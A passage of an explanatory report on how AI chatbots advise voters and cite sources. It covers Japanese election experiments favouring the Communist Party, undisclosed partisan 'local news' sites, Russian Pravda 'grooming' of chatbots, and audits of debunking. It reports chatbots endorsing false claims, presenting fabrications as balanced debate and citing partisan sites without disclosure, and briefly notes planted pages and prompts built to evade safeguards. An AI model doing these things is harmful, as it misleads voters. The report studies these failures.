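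Stating a single left-leaning opinion changed the JCP's share. The table shows how many percentage points each opinion added, compared with no opinion. The second column counts the parties that took that side in a questionnaire from the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, including those that only leaned that way. The Grok column is for the version without X.

| Left-leaning opinion | Parties on that side | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok |
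|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 8 | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| Don't amend the constitution | 3 | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 |
| Move away from nuclear power | 5 | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 |
| Let spouses keep separate surnames | 6 | 9 | 48 | 44 | 28 |
| Cooperate with China | 4, without the JCP | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 3 | 1 | −7 | 6 | −1 |
| Cut the consumption tax | 10 | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 |
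| Average of all 12 issues | | 29 | 53 | 48 | 60 |

On corporate donations, the most striking case, eight of the eleven parties leaned towards a ban, yet the version of Grok that also searched X recommended the JCP almost every time. On the constitution, two other left-wing parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, shared the JCP's position, and the same version of Grok moved 98 points towards the JCP.

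Some models recommended the JCP to voters whose views on China it didn't match especially well. When *Yomiuri* asked whether Japan should strengthen relations with China, the JCP had answered "neither", while the Social Democratic Party and the centre-right party Innovation had agreed.

On average, most of the models steered left-leaning voters towards the JCP, but not on every issue. Support for a lower consumption tax barely helped the JCP, perhaps because nearly every party wanted some kind of cut. When a voter wanted more foreign workers to save companies from bankruptcy, GPT-5 Mini shifted 72 points towards the LDP.

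Right-leaning opinions produced a similar concentration on the LDP. Six parties supported or leaned toward amending the constitution, but the LDP's share rose by 50 to 68 points when the voter agreed with them. Changing the voter's gender moved it by 7 points at most.

Refusals were also uneven. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21% of right-leaning profiles and 16% of left-leaning ones, and for 38% of profiles of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

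### Closed newspapers and an open party site

According to Miyazaki and Hall, some newspapers block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, but the Japanese Communist Party leaves its site open, so the models find plenty of its pages and cite them. Some models also treat the party's newspaper, *Akahata*, as independent journalism, which would give the party's views more authority than they deserve.

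There is good evidence that reputable publishers block crawlers more than others do. A website usually does this with robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may collect its pages. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked the files of thousands of sites graded by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the reputable news sites with such a file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites' share was 23% in September 2023.

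But robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore. Some sites also refuse to send crawlers their pages, and the gap between reputable and misinformation sites was smaller here. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused two crawlers associated with the AI company Anthropic. These figures show that blocking can change the mix of pages that remain, but not how much it helped the JCP, partly because a party's website isn't a misinformation site.

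Japanese newspapers have tried to block AI companies from their sites, with mixed success. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) says that its members' major news sites use robots.txt, but that some of their articles appeared as references in AI answers anyway. Two national papers, *Asahi* and *Nikkei*, allege the same in a lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes the suit without naming the company. Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026) reports a further complaint that Google uses one index for ordinary and AI search, so a paper can't leave AI search without also leaving ordinary search. The publishers want AI companies to ask permission, so they have a reason to stress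 every breach. But if they are right, the models could read more journalism than the explanation assumes.

The Japanese Communist Party has the opposite aim. Its election platform, *高市自民・維新政権と正面から対決し、自民党政治そのものを変える* (2026), is free to read online. In the title, the party promises to confront Takaichi's government head-on and change LDP politics itself, and in the text it attacks the government over prices, political funding and relations with China. Its daily newspaper, *Akahata*, regularly publishes articles on parliament, defence, work and the cost of living on the same website. A small party without a daily newspaper would struggle to publish as much.

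The explanation fits GPT-5 Mini best. Miyazaki and Hall found that party sites, primarily the JCP's, supplied the most links in 42.2% of its answers, compared with 25.0% for television news and only 12.9% for national newspapers. The JCP's site was also the second most cited website for the version of Grok that searched only the web, and the third for the version that also searched X. Only 0.1% of Gemini's answers contained a link, so there is almost no evidence about which sources it used.

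### Is Akahata news?

Miyazaki and Hall tested whether four of the models could tell party material from journalism by asking them to label 30 web addresses as either news media or public relations. The list had seven national newspapers, six television networks, a news page from each of the eleven parties, and six decoys, including a university, a pop group and a car company. Each model labeled the full list 100 times with search off and 100 times with search on, in a new order each time.

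The models almost always recognised the newspapers and broadcasters. The paper's chart appears to show the following shares of runs in which they labelled *Akahata* as news media.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 91% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 22% | 13% |

Only GPT-4o Mini regularly called *Akahata* news. Free Systems says the models in general frequently made this mistake, which is too broad. Search didn't reliably correct it, and Gemini made the mistake 7% of the time without search and 36% with it. GPT-4o Mini also seems to have called the right-wing Japan Conservative Party's news page journalism about half the time, so its mistake wasn't limited to the Communist paper.

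Miyazaki and Hall caution that it isn't clearly wrong to call *Akahata* news. It has a newspaper's masthead, news-style articles and signed editorials. When Donald Trump endorsed Takaichi two days before the election, *Akahata*, *Nikkei* and the broadcaster TV Asahi all covered the endorsement in the same format.

The test offered only two labels, and a party newspaper partly fits both. *Akahata* can report an event accurately, but its owner has a declared stake in the outcome of an election, so it remains an advocacy source when the question is how to vote. The paper is open about its owner, unlike sites that hide who runs them, and a human reader in Japan may well know whose paper it is. An assistant could solve most of the problem with a brief attribution, such as "according to *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper". The labelling test was separate from the voting advice task, so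 it doesn't show whether the models did this when giving advice.

### Did the open website cause the recommendations?

Mistaking *Akahata* for journalism does not appear to be the main cause, because the models that made the mistake more often tended to favour the JCP less. GPT-4o Mini classified *Akahata* as news in more than 90% of runs and had the weakest pull towards the JCP, at 29 points on average. GPT-5 Mini rarely made the mistake and had a pull of 53 points.

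Grok's results also count against the wider explanation. National newspapers were the leading type of source in 48.0% of its answers when it searched only the web, and in 41.2% when it also searched X. In the web-only searches, the site it cited most was *Nikkei*, one of the papers suing to keep an AI company out. Yet Grok showed the largest swings of any model. Reading or at least citing newspapers did not spread its recommendations among the left-wing parties. Miyazaki and Hall write that the citation patterns don't explain the differences between models.

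Adding posts from X considerably changed the sources Grok used, and X became its most cited site. The JCP's overall share of recommendations fell by only 1.0 point, while Reiwa's rose by 1.9 points.

The links may also be a result of the recommendation. The models had to give a reason, so a model that had already chosen the JCP would naturally link to the JCP's page on the issue. There would then be many links to the party's site even if the site hadn't influenced the choice.

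Assistants can read other parties' sites too. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) asked three models about the policies and principles of named parties. The parties' own websites received 60% to 65% of the citations in Japan and 25% to 45% in the United States. A Japanese-language paper by the same team, *生成エンジンにおける引用脆弱性の解明* (望月, 小松 and colleagues, 2026), gives figures by party. The websites of three parties other than the JCP received 70% to 90% of the citations in answers about those parties, while the LDP's received only 21% to 48%. Questions that name a party make links to its site more likely, so the figures don't measure what a model reads when a voter asks for advice. They do show that the JCP isn't unusual in having a website that models can read, though the volume of *Akahata*'s articles might set it apart.

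In their strongest test, on 11 March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall ran the 1,100 profiles again on four of the models, with and without web search. If the models favoured the JCP only because of pages they found while answering, the effect should have disappeared without search. It remained in all four, though it was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. In GPT-4o Mini and Grok, it was as large as with search or slightly larger.

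According to the paper's supplement, the link between left-leaning opinions and the JCP seems to be a structural feature of the models rather than a response to web search. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which attributes the pattern to the information environment. Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center goes further in *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, stating that the accessible sources drive the results.

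Part of the explanation still has some support. GPT-5 Mini relied on party sites more than the other models did, and it lost much of its preference for the JCP when search was turned off. This isn't conclusive, because turning off search removed every page, not just the party's. A better experiment would hide only the JCP's website from search and test whether the recommendations changed.

The website may also have affected the models earlier, during training, when years of freely available *Akahata* articles could have led them to associate left-wing positions with the JCP. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Newspaper blocking is a less likely cause for GPT-4o Mini, whose knowledge ends in October 2023, when far fewer news sites blocked AI crawlers.

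### Other possible causes

The profiles gave the models very little information. A voter who says only that the constitution should stay as it is could support any of three parties, but the prompt allowed only one. A model that always breaks the tie in the same way will assign all such voters to the same party. The JCP is an easy choice because it is much older than Reiwa and probably appears more often in the models' training data.

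The prompt always named the JCP before Reiwa and the Social Democratic Party, which might have helped it, since models can favour an option because of its position in a list. But order can't fully explain the result, because the Centrist Reform Coalition, which also leaned towards banning corporate donations, was listed even earlier.

Wording may be another cause. The voter who leaned left on defence said that Japan should achieve peace through diplomacy, and the Japanese Communist Party's platform promises a peaceful Japan and Asia through diplomacy. Wan and colleagues found that models tend to follow pages that closely match the question. Similar language could have the same effect here, whether it appeared in search results or in training data. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the wording of the opinions affects the recommendations.

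Outside Japan, too, chatbots seem to reduce a crowded ballot to two parties. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots mostly matched right-wing preferences with the far-right PVV and left-wing ones with the GroenLinks-PvdA alliance.

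The models' use of *Akahata* can't explain the Dutch results or why Japanese voters with right-leaning views were matched with the LDP. A general tendency to choose one familiar party for each side would explain both, but not why the models chose a party as small as the JCP when both Dutch parties were large.

### Newer models gave similar advice

On 17 March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall tested four stronger models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With search on, left-leaning opinions raised the JCP's share by roughly 40 to 60 points in all four. Three of them also gave usable results with search off.

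| Model | Rise in JCP share, search on | Rise in JCP share, search off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Search made little difference, which is further evidence that the association comes from the models themselves rather than from search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no figure without search because it refused to answer for 96 of 100 profiles. With search off, Claude refused to name a party for any voter who gave no opinion, but it always named one when the voter gave an opinion.

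These numbers are rougher than the earlier ones. The researchers used only 100 profiles per test, and the baseline comes from just the four that gave no opinion. The election was also over, so a model with search could have looked up the result. The companies have since released newer models.

### Licensed news and a common list of positions

Hall proposes that publishers negotiate access for AI companies, through licences or special feeds, instead of blocking them. Free Systems discloses that Hall receives consulting income from Meta, which builds AI models, and from Forum AI. The proposal would still make sense despite these ties, because publishers would get paid and assistants would have more reporting to read. It might help with a model like GPT-5 Mini, but Grok's results suggest that it wouldn't be enough, because Grok already cited newspapers more than any other type of source.

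The other proposal is for election commissions or nonpartisan groups to publish every party's positions in a standard format that software can read. Voting guides in Europe already collect such data. Hall cites the Dutch StemWijzer, which had nearly 7 million users in the week before the 2017 election, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which had over 21 million in 2021. An assistant that checked such a list would find that the JCP had not backed closer relations with China, and that seven other parties leaned towards a ban on corporate donations.

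The assistant can't use a list to choose among eight parties that agree, though. If a voter mentions only corporate donations, an honest assistant would name all eight and ask what else matters to the voter. This requires no new data, but the prompt in the experiment didn't allow more than one name.

Common data might also reduce the advantage of a party that publishes a lot. Hall expects other parties to seek the same advantage by writing their pages for AI models, much as they learned to write for search engines. Hall also wants assistants to check parties' claims against independent evidence, since even a perfect list of positions would record only what each party says it will do.

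## Campaign sites and state media cited as news

In the 2026 US midterms, chatbots also cited websites that looked like local newspapers but, unlike the openly party-owned *Akahata*, didn't disclose who ran them.

### The Kalamazoo Beacon

NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. NPR found 16 stories on the site, all about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), an account of NPR's 30 October report.

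The stories may be accurate, and McCann may have a good plan. But a site that covers only one candidate is not enough to show that the candidate's plan is the "most detailed". The word "published" is also a problem, because a candidate with a website built to publicise their policies will seem to have more of a plan than a rival without one.

The Beacon also marks its articles as "news articles" in its source code, which people don't normally see but programs that collect web pages read. It is unclear whether this affected ChatGPT's choice.

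The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. Each candidate also has a second site with opinion articles urging people to vote for them. Newspapers also separate news from opinion, so this separation makes the first site look more like reporting. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified a group of 37 sites that includes these ten. Most of the candidates they promote are Democrats, though some are running for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

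NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. Several groups it contacted denied involvement or didn't reply. An assistant would be wrong to describe the Beacon as McCann's campaign site, since McCann may have had nothing to do with it. After reading 16 headlines, an assistant could accurately call it "a site of unknown ownership that has published only articles about McCann".

NPR's test had only about 40 answers, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of them. All of the answers were about competitive House races, where the network is active, so the rate for election questions in general is probably much lower. House races are good targets for this sort of site because national newspapers rarely cover a single district in detail, so a handful of articles can make up much of what a search finds.

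### NewsGuard's audit of election answers

Researchers call partisan sites that imitate local newspapers "pink slime". NewsGuard's analysts tested how often chatbots cite them and published the results in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, and 48.2% cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site, although other links sometimes followed.

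The percentages for each chatbot correspond to 24 answers apiece.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

A single answer changes a score by about four points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to explain by chance.

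The analysts used election prompts involving twelve partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. A question on a subject that a partisan site has covered is more likely to bring up that site than a question picked at random. The 48.2% citation rate therefore applies to questions on subjects these sites have covered, and most voters' questions may not be like that. Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, 80 didn't warn the reader. This is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on how often the sites appear.

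Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, which works out to 61 and 20 answers. These add up to the 81 answers that cited any partisan site, so it seems that no answer cited partisan sites from both sides.

NewsGuard attributes the gap to the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. This is plausible, because a site with more articles has more chances to match a query. The number of sites can't be the reason, since the analysts picked six from each side. But with only two groups of six sites, other differences between them could also be responsible.

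The advantage is also unlikely to belong to one party permanently. The Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news* found that both progressive and conservative funders pay for such sites. It traced the vast majority of them to one network, Metric Media, which had more than 1,100 sites and ties to conservative and pro-business groups. Most pink slime sites carried no locally reported stories.

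Like the American College of Pediatricians, two new sites in Alaska have names that could mislead readers. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on 30 May 2026, in time for a close Senate race. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported that American Independent Media was behind that site and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the other, The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

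NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and people are more likely to buy it if they believe chatbots leave such information out. NewsGuard's analysts also wrote the audit, and *Politico* didn't repeat it.

Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article as saying that voters are "unknowingly being served partisan talking points". That claim is stronger than the published figures support, because they only measure which sites the chatbots cited. An answer could link to The Alaska Navigator for the date of a debate without repeating any partisan talking points.

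### When one side has published most

The Beacon had little competition. In a data void, where reliable pages are scarce, an unreliable page can rank highly without anyone manipulating the ranking system.

The idea of a data void comes from research on search engines. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, apply it to chatbots that search the web. They argue that a false claim will reach a user only if the user asks something very specific, reputable outlets have ignored the subject, and the chatbot's own safeguards fail.

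Some voids last only until reporters cover a rumour, while others last for years because the subject is too small to interest anyone except its promoters. A void can also exist in one language and not another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. The chatbot found the Turkish page and explained it in English, which few people could have done with an ordinary search engine.

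Huo describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese government's control of the media, and they found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. There are plenty of web pages in Chinese, but the government has influenced what most of them can contain, so a model can draw on many pages and still get mainly one side.

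### Did someone plant the pages for AI to find?

The data void explanation can be true even if nobody had chatbots in mind. A rival explanation is that propagandists publish pages hoping AI models will absorb them, a practice researchers call "grooming" the models.

A Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda (Russian for "truth") aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, has published a similar argument that foreign state outlets often publish mainly to get false claims into AI models.

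A planted page could reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. An AI company might collect the page as training data, and the model might then repeat its claims from memory, even with search turned off. Or the page might sit in a search index until an assistant retrieves it. Training would be harder to undo, since the company would have to retrain the model or correct it some other way. If the page is only in the index, a search company could remove it or rank it lower, or a newspaper could publish a better article.

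Alyukov and colleagues tried to find out which explanation fits better. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through their ordinary websites. They ran four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims that reputable media had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

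Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if Russia had groomed the models, links to Pravda sites would turn up for all sorts of prompts. But all 34 answers with such links came from narrow prompts. The links appeared in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure stories and 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, but in none of the 96 answers about the three well-known claims. The researchers conclude that the links reflect gaps in reliable information, not manipulation.

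The evidence suggests that people asking about well-covered subjects face little risk from the Pravda network, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist who wanted chatbots to find a page would have good reason to choose a subject that nobody else covers, and the results would then look just like these. Someone wrote the stories about laboratories and may have planted them, even if the data void explains why a chatbot might use them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose.

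The test also can't show whether Pravda's claims had entered the models' training data, because the chatbots could search the web. Repeating it with search turned off, as Miyazaki and Hall did for the Japanese election, would be a first step toward finding out. The 416 answers also came from only 13 different prompts, all in English.

The best remedy depends partly on which explanation is right. If the problem is a void, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies display warnings on the affected searches and work with news organisations to fill the gaps. If the problem is planting, excluding a list of sites would help more, at least until the operators registered new ones. Alyukov and colleagues also point out that Russian disinformation campaigns exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, so reports that overstate the threat can help the people running the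 campaigns.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

In the same test, 5% of answers supported a false claim, while 8% linked to a Pravda site.

An answer cites a page if it names it or links to it, repeats a claim if it tells the reader what the claim is, and endorses a claim if it presents it as true. Suppose an assistant writes, "Russian outlets say Ukraine bombed the monastery, but Russia shelled it", and links to one of those outlets. It has cited the outlet and repeated the claim without endorsing it, as a newspaper does when it reports on propaganda. If the assistant writes, "Ukraine bombed the monastery", it has endorsed the claim, with or without a link.

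Alyukov and colleagues examined 416 chatbot answers. Of these, 21 endorsed a false claim and 34 linked to a Pravda site, but the two groups overlapped little, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

The two faults appeared mostly in different chatbots. Gemini endorsed false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which is about 14 of the 21, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. An audit that counted only links would have ranked Copilot the worst of the four and missed most of Gemini's errors. Gemini was also the least consistent. Copies of it gave conflicting answers to the same prompt 17% of the time on average, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots, so one user might have seen a correction where another saw the false claim.

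Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing its claim, about two-thirds cautioned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The other third presented Pravda's version as one of several "conflicting reports", which is false balance if one of the reports is invented. Adding those ten or so answers to the 21 would raise the failure rate from 5% to about 7%. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

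This distinction also helps explain why NewsGuard's 33% was so much higher. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and didn't publish its full list of prompts.

### False stories in chatbots, search results and AI summaries

A chatbot that endorses some false claims may still be better than what people used before. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots in July 2026 and also compared them with search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda.

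The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, along the lines of "Did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots in the test and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

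NPR asked three things about each answer:

- whether it began with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources anywhere
- whether it reached the right conclusion

An answer with three yeses counted as a successful debunking, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

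NPR counted an ordinary search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine false links and one correction would pass, although someone might click on one of the nine. Even with this generous rule for search engines, chatbots failed less often. To keep the comparison fair, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all, so muddled answers didn't count against the chatbots here.

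The AI summaries above search results debunked the stories more often than not, but they failed to challenge them more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to challenge most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing therefore accounts for part of the gap between AI summaries and ordinary links. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing's result rests on fewer than 15 summaries.

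Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, since a test made of false stories can't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. The second is weaker, because the first page of ordinary search results also has links, and NPR gave search engines credit for them.

For the most part, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines did. The chatbots' advantage may therefore come from how they used the pages they found, since it doesn't seem to come from avoiding propaganda sites. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which a reader given only a list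 of links would have had to work out.

For at least one chatbot, Claude, state-aligned sites appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Those sites may have caused the failures, or little else may have been written about the stories in question. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which supports the second possibility, or at least shows that it is common.

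Caulfield recommends asking the chatbot again and telling it to look at the evidence and sources before summarising them. The second answer, he says, is usually better.

### "15-minute cities"

The false stories in NPR's test had clear corrections. A subject is harder to summarize when a conspiracy theory has developed around a real policy that people also have ordinary reasons to dislike.

A 15-minute city is a planning idea in which residents can reach shops, schools and other everyday places quickly from home. Conspiracy theorists claim it is a plan by a global elite to monitor and control people. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared Google's results on this subject with its results on "chemtrails", the older theory that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather or climate programme. For a week in January 2026, they ran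 general searches and searches in the language of believers, such as "15 minute city segregation".

The AI Overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theory on both subjects, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers found this most worrying because a reader may stop at the summary. The wording of the query made a noticeable difference, especially when it suggested that the person searching already believed the theory. Google said in reply that AI Overviews aim to match web content to the words in the query, so a word such as "segregation" probably has the same effect as "death tax".

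The clearest example in the article is debatable. Google answered the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" by saying that critics focus on "the control aspect", "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Kasianenko and colleagues treat this as promoting the theory, but it could also describe a reasonable worry about cameras and sensors in cities, which informed people disagree about. A good answer would say plainly that there is no secret plan to confine people, and then set out the real arguments about traffic restrictions and data collection. Deciding whether a summary has confused the theory with these arguments takes judgment, so other researchers might not arrive at exactly 12.5%.

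The summaries about chemtrails rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. Researchers criticised Google in 2015 for giving it visibility, and Google then moved problematic results down. Kasianenko and colleagues take this as evidence that Google could protect other subjects. But the theory has been around since the 1990s, which has given scientists and reporters much longer to publish corrections. Both the lower ranking and the corrections probably helped. Google can quickly lower the ranking of results about a new theory, but corrections take time to build up.

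Kasianenko and colleagues also criticise the debunking itself, which often consisted of little more than calling the theory "misinformation", without giving facts or reasons. Someone who already suspects a cover-up is unlikely to change their mind because Google uses that word. Ordinary results for searches in believers' language also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories.

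### Why other audits found much higher rates

Two other audits from 2026 reported higher figures, but both counted citations and used broader lists of outlets than Alyukov and colleagues did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, found state-aligned media in 57% of answers. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, found state-controlled sources in 35% of answers to foreign policy questions.

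| Test | What counted | Questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misinformation Review* | Supporting a false claim | 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation | 5% |
| *Misinformation Review* | Linking to the Pravda network | The same | 8% |
| Forum AI | Citing state-controlled media, such as RT or China's *Global Times* | Foreign policy | 35% |
| FDD | Citing state-aligned media, including Al Jazeera | Three international conflicts | 57% |

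The FDD audit *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025 with roughly 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. A third of the questions were neutral, and the rest were versions worded to favour one side. FDD's regional experts decided by hand which outlets were state-aligned.

FDD's most important decision was to include Al Jazeera on its list, since the chatbots cited it for 52% of the questions. Siskind argues that Qatar's government provides most of the network's money, members of the ruling family run it, and the country restricts its media. The BBC also receives public funding, but FDD left it off the list because it has editorial freedom. An audit that classed Al Jazeera as journalism would probably have reported a rate well below 57%.

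Classifying each outlet as propaganda or not also ignores how a government's stake varies by subject. Qatar has helped to mediate between Israel and Hamas, so it has a stake in how people see the war in Gaza. It has much less at stake in Taiwan, where Qatar's Al Jazeera appeared for 30% of the neutral questions. *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department owns, has an obvious stake in Taiwan and appeared for 20% of all the questions about it. Counting both outlets as propaganda treats their reports on Taiwan as equally problematic.

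Whether state media is an appropriate source also depends on the question. In one question, FDD asked what military technology the United States had given Taiwan and how Beijing had responded. *China Daily* is a reasonable source for the second half, as long as the answer identifies it. ChatGPT instead cited Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet that the US State Department has called an affiliate of Hezbollah, which seems an unnecessary source for Beijing's response.

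FDD also ended every prompt with "Cite your sources." The more links an answer has, the more likely at least one leads to an outlet on the list. If each link independently had a 5% chance of doing so, an answer with three links would have a 14% chance of including at least one such link, and an answer with 15 links would have a 54% chance. A chatbot that listed more of its sources would therefore look worse than one that listed fewer, even if it relied on state media no more.

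Siskind attributes the high rate mainly to state media publishing a great deal and leaving it open to AI companies, much as Miyazaki and Hall argued about the Japanese Communist Party. The memo cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages for answers. It also describes questions for which a chatbot cited Pravda or Al Mayadeen when neither appeared in Google's first 100 results. But there are only four such examples, and NPR's comparison, which covered every question in its test, found similar rates for AI answers and search results.

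FDD didn't measure how often the chatbots endorsed a false claim. Siskind acknowledges that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. When asked which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control, ChatGPT wrote that the military controlled more than 50% of the territory. The two pages it linked gave figures of 70% and 81% in their headlines, but those figures included no-go zones or areas under displacement orders. The links were poor support for the answer, but ChatGPT had not repeated their figures.

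Siskind considers such citations harmful anyway, because people who click on a link to check an answer may land on something more extreme than the answer itself. This concern is reasonable, but it applies only to the most careful readers. Many people never open a link and see only the text of the answer, which the 57% figure doesn't measure.

Forum AI's 35% is harder to assess. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, gives rates of 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. If each of the four chatbots answered the same number of foreign policy questions, Claude and Gemini would have averaged about 22%. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with help from foreign policy experts. Forum AI has an interest in showing that AI companies need outside evaluators, and its chief executive, Campbell Brown, made that argument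 when presenting the results. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, while the other three companies didn't comment.

The Star reports that the chatbots relied on state-owned media "as reliable sources of information". A count of citations can't establish that, because an answer that quotes RT to contradict it would raise the 35% just as much as one that presents RT's claims as fact.

Siskind wants AI companies to keep lists of state-aligned outlets, rank those outlets lower and label them in answers. The labels would address the fault that both NewsGuard's midterms audit and Alyukov and colleagues' test found, but someone would have to maintain the lists. When FDD's researchers gave Claude a list of outlets from the study and asked which were state-aligned, it missed Iran's Press TV and the Palestinian Authority's news agency WAFA, and named a Cuban agency that wasn't on the list. The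 Kalamazoo Beacon would be harder to classify, because even NPR's reporters couldn't find out who owned it.

Voters need to know that the Beacon covers only one candidate, even if everything on the site is true. Counting how often a chatbot endorses false claims would miss this problem. A useful audit of campaign sites would check whether the answer identifies them and covers the other candidates. For an invented story about a monastery, the audit would mainly check whether the answer rejects it.

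NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. The answer attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and described its supposed report. *Le Point* had published no such story. The claim came from a video imitating the magazine, and pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government. NPR didn't count this as a successful debunking. Someone who stopped reading after the first few lines would have believed that a well-known French magazine had reported the claim.

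## An experiment on search summaries that take a side

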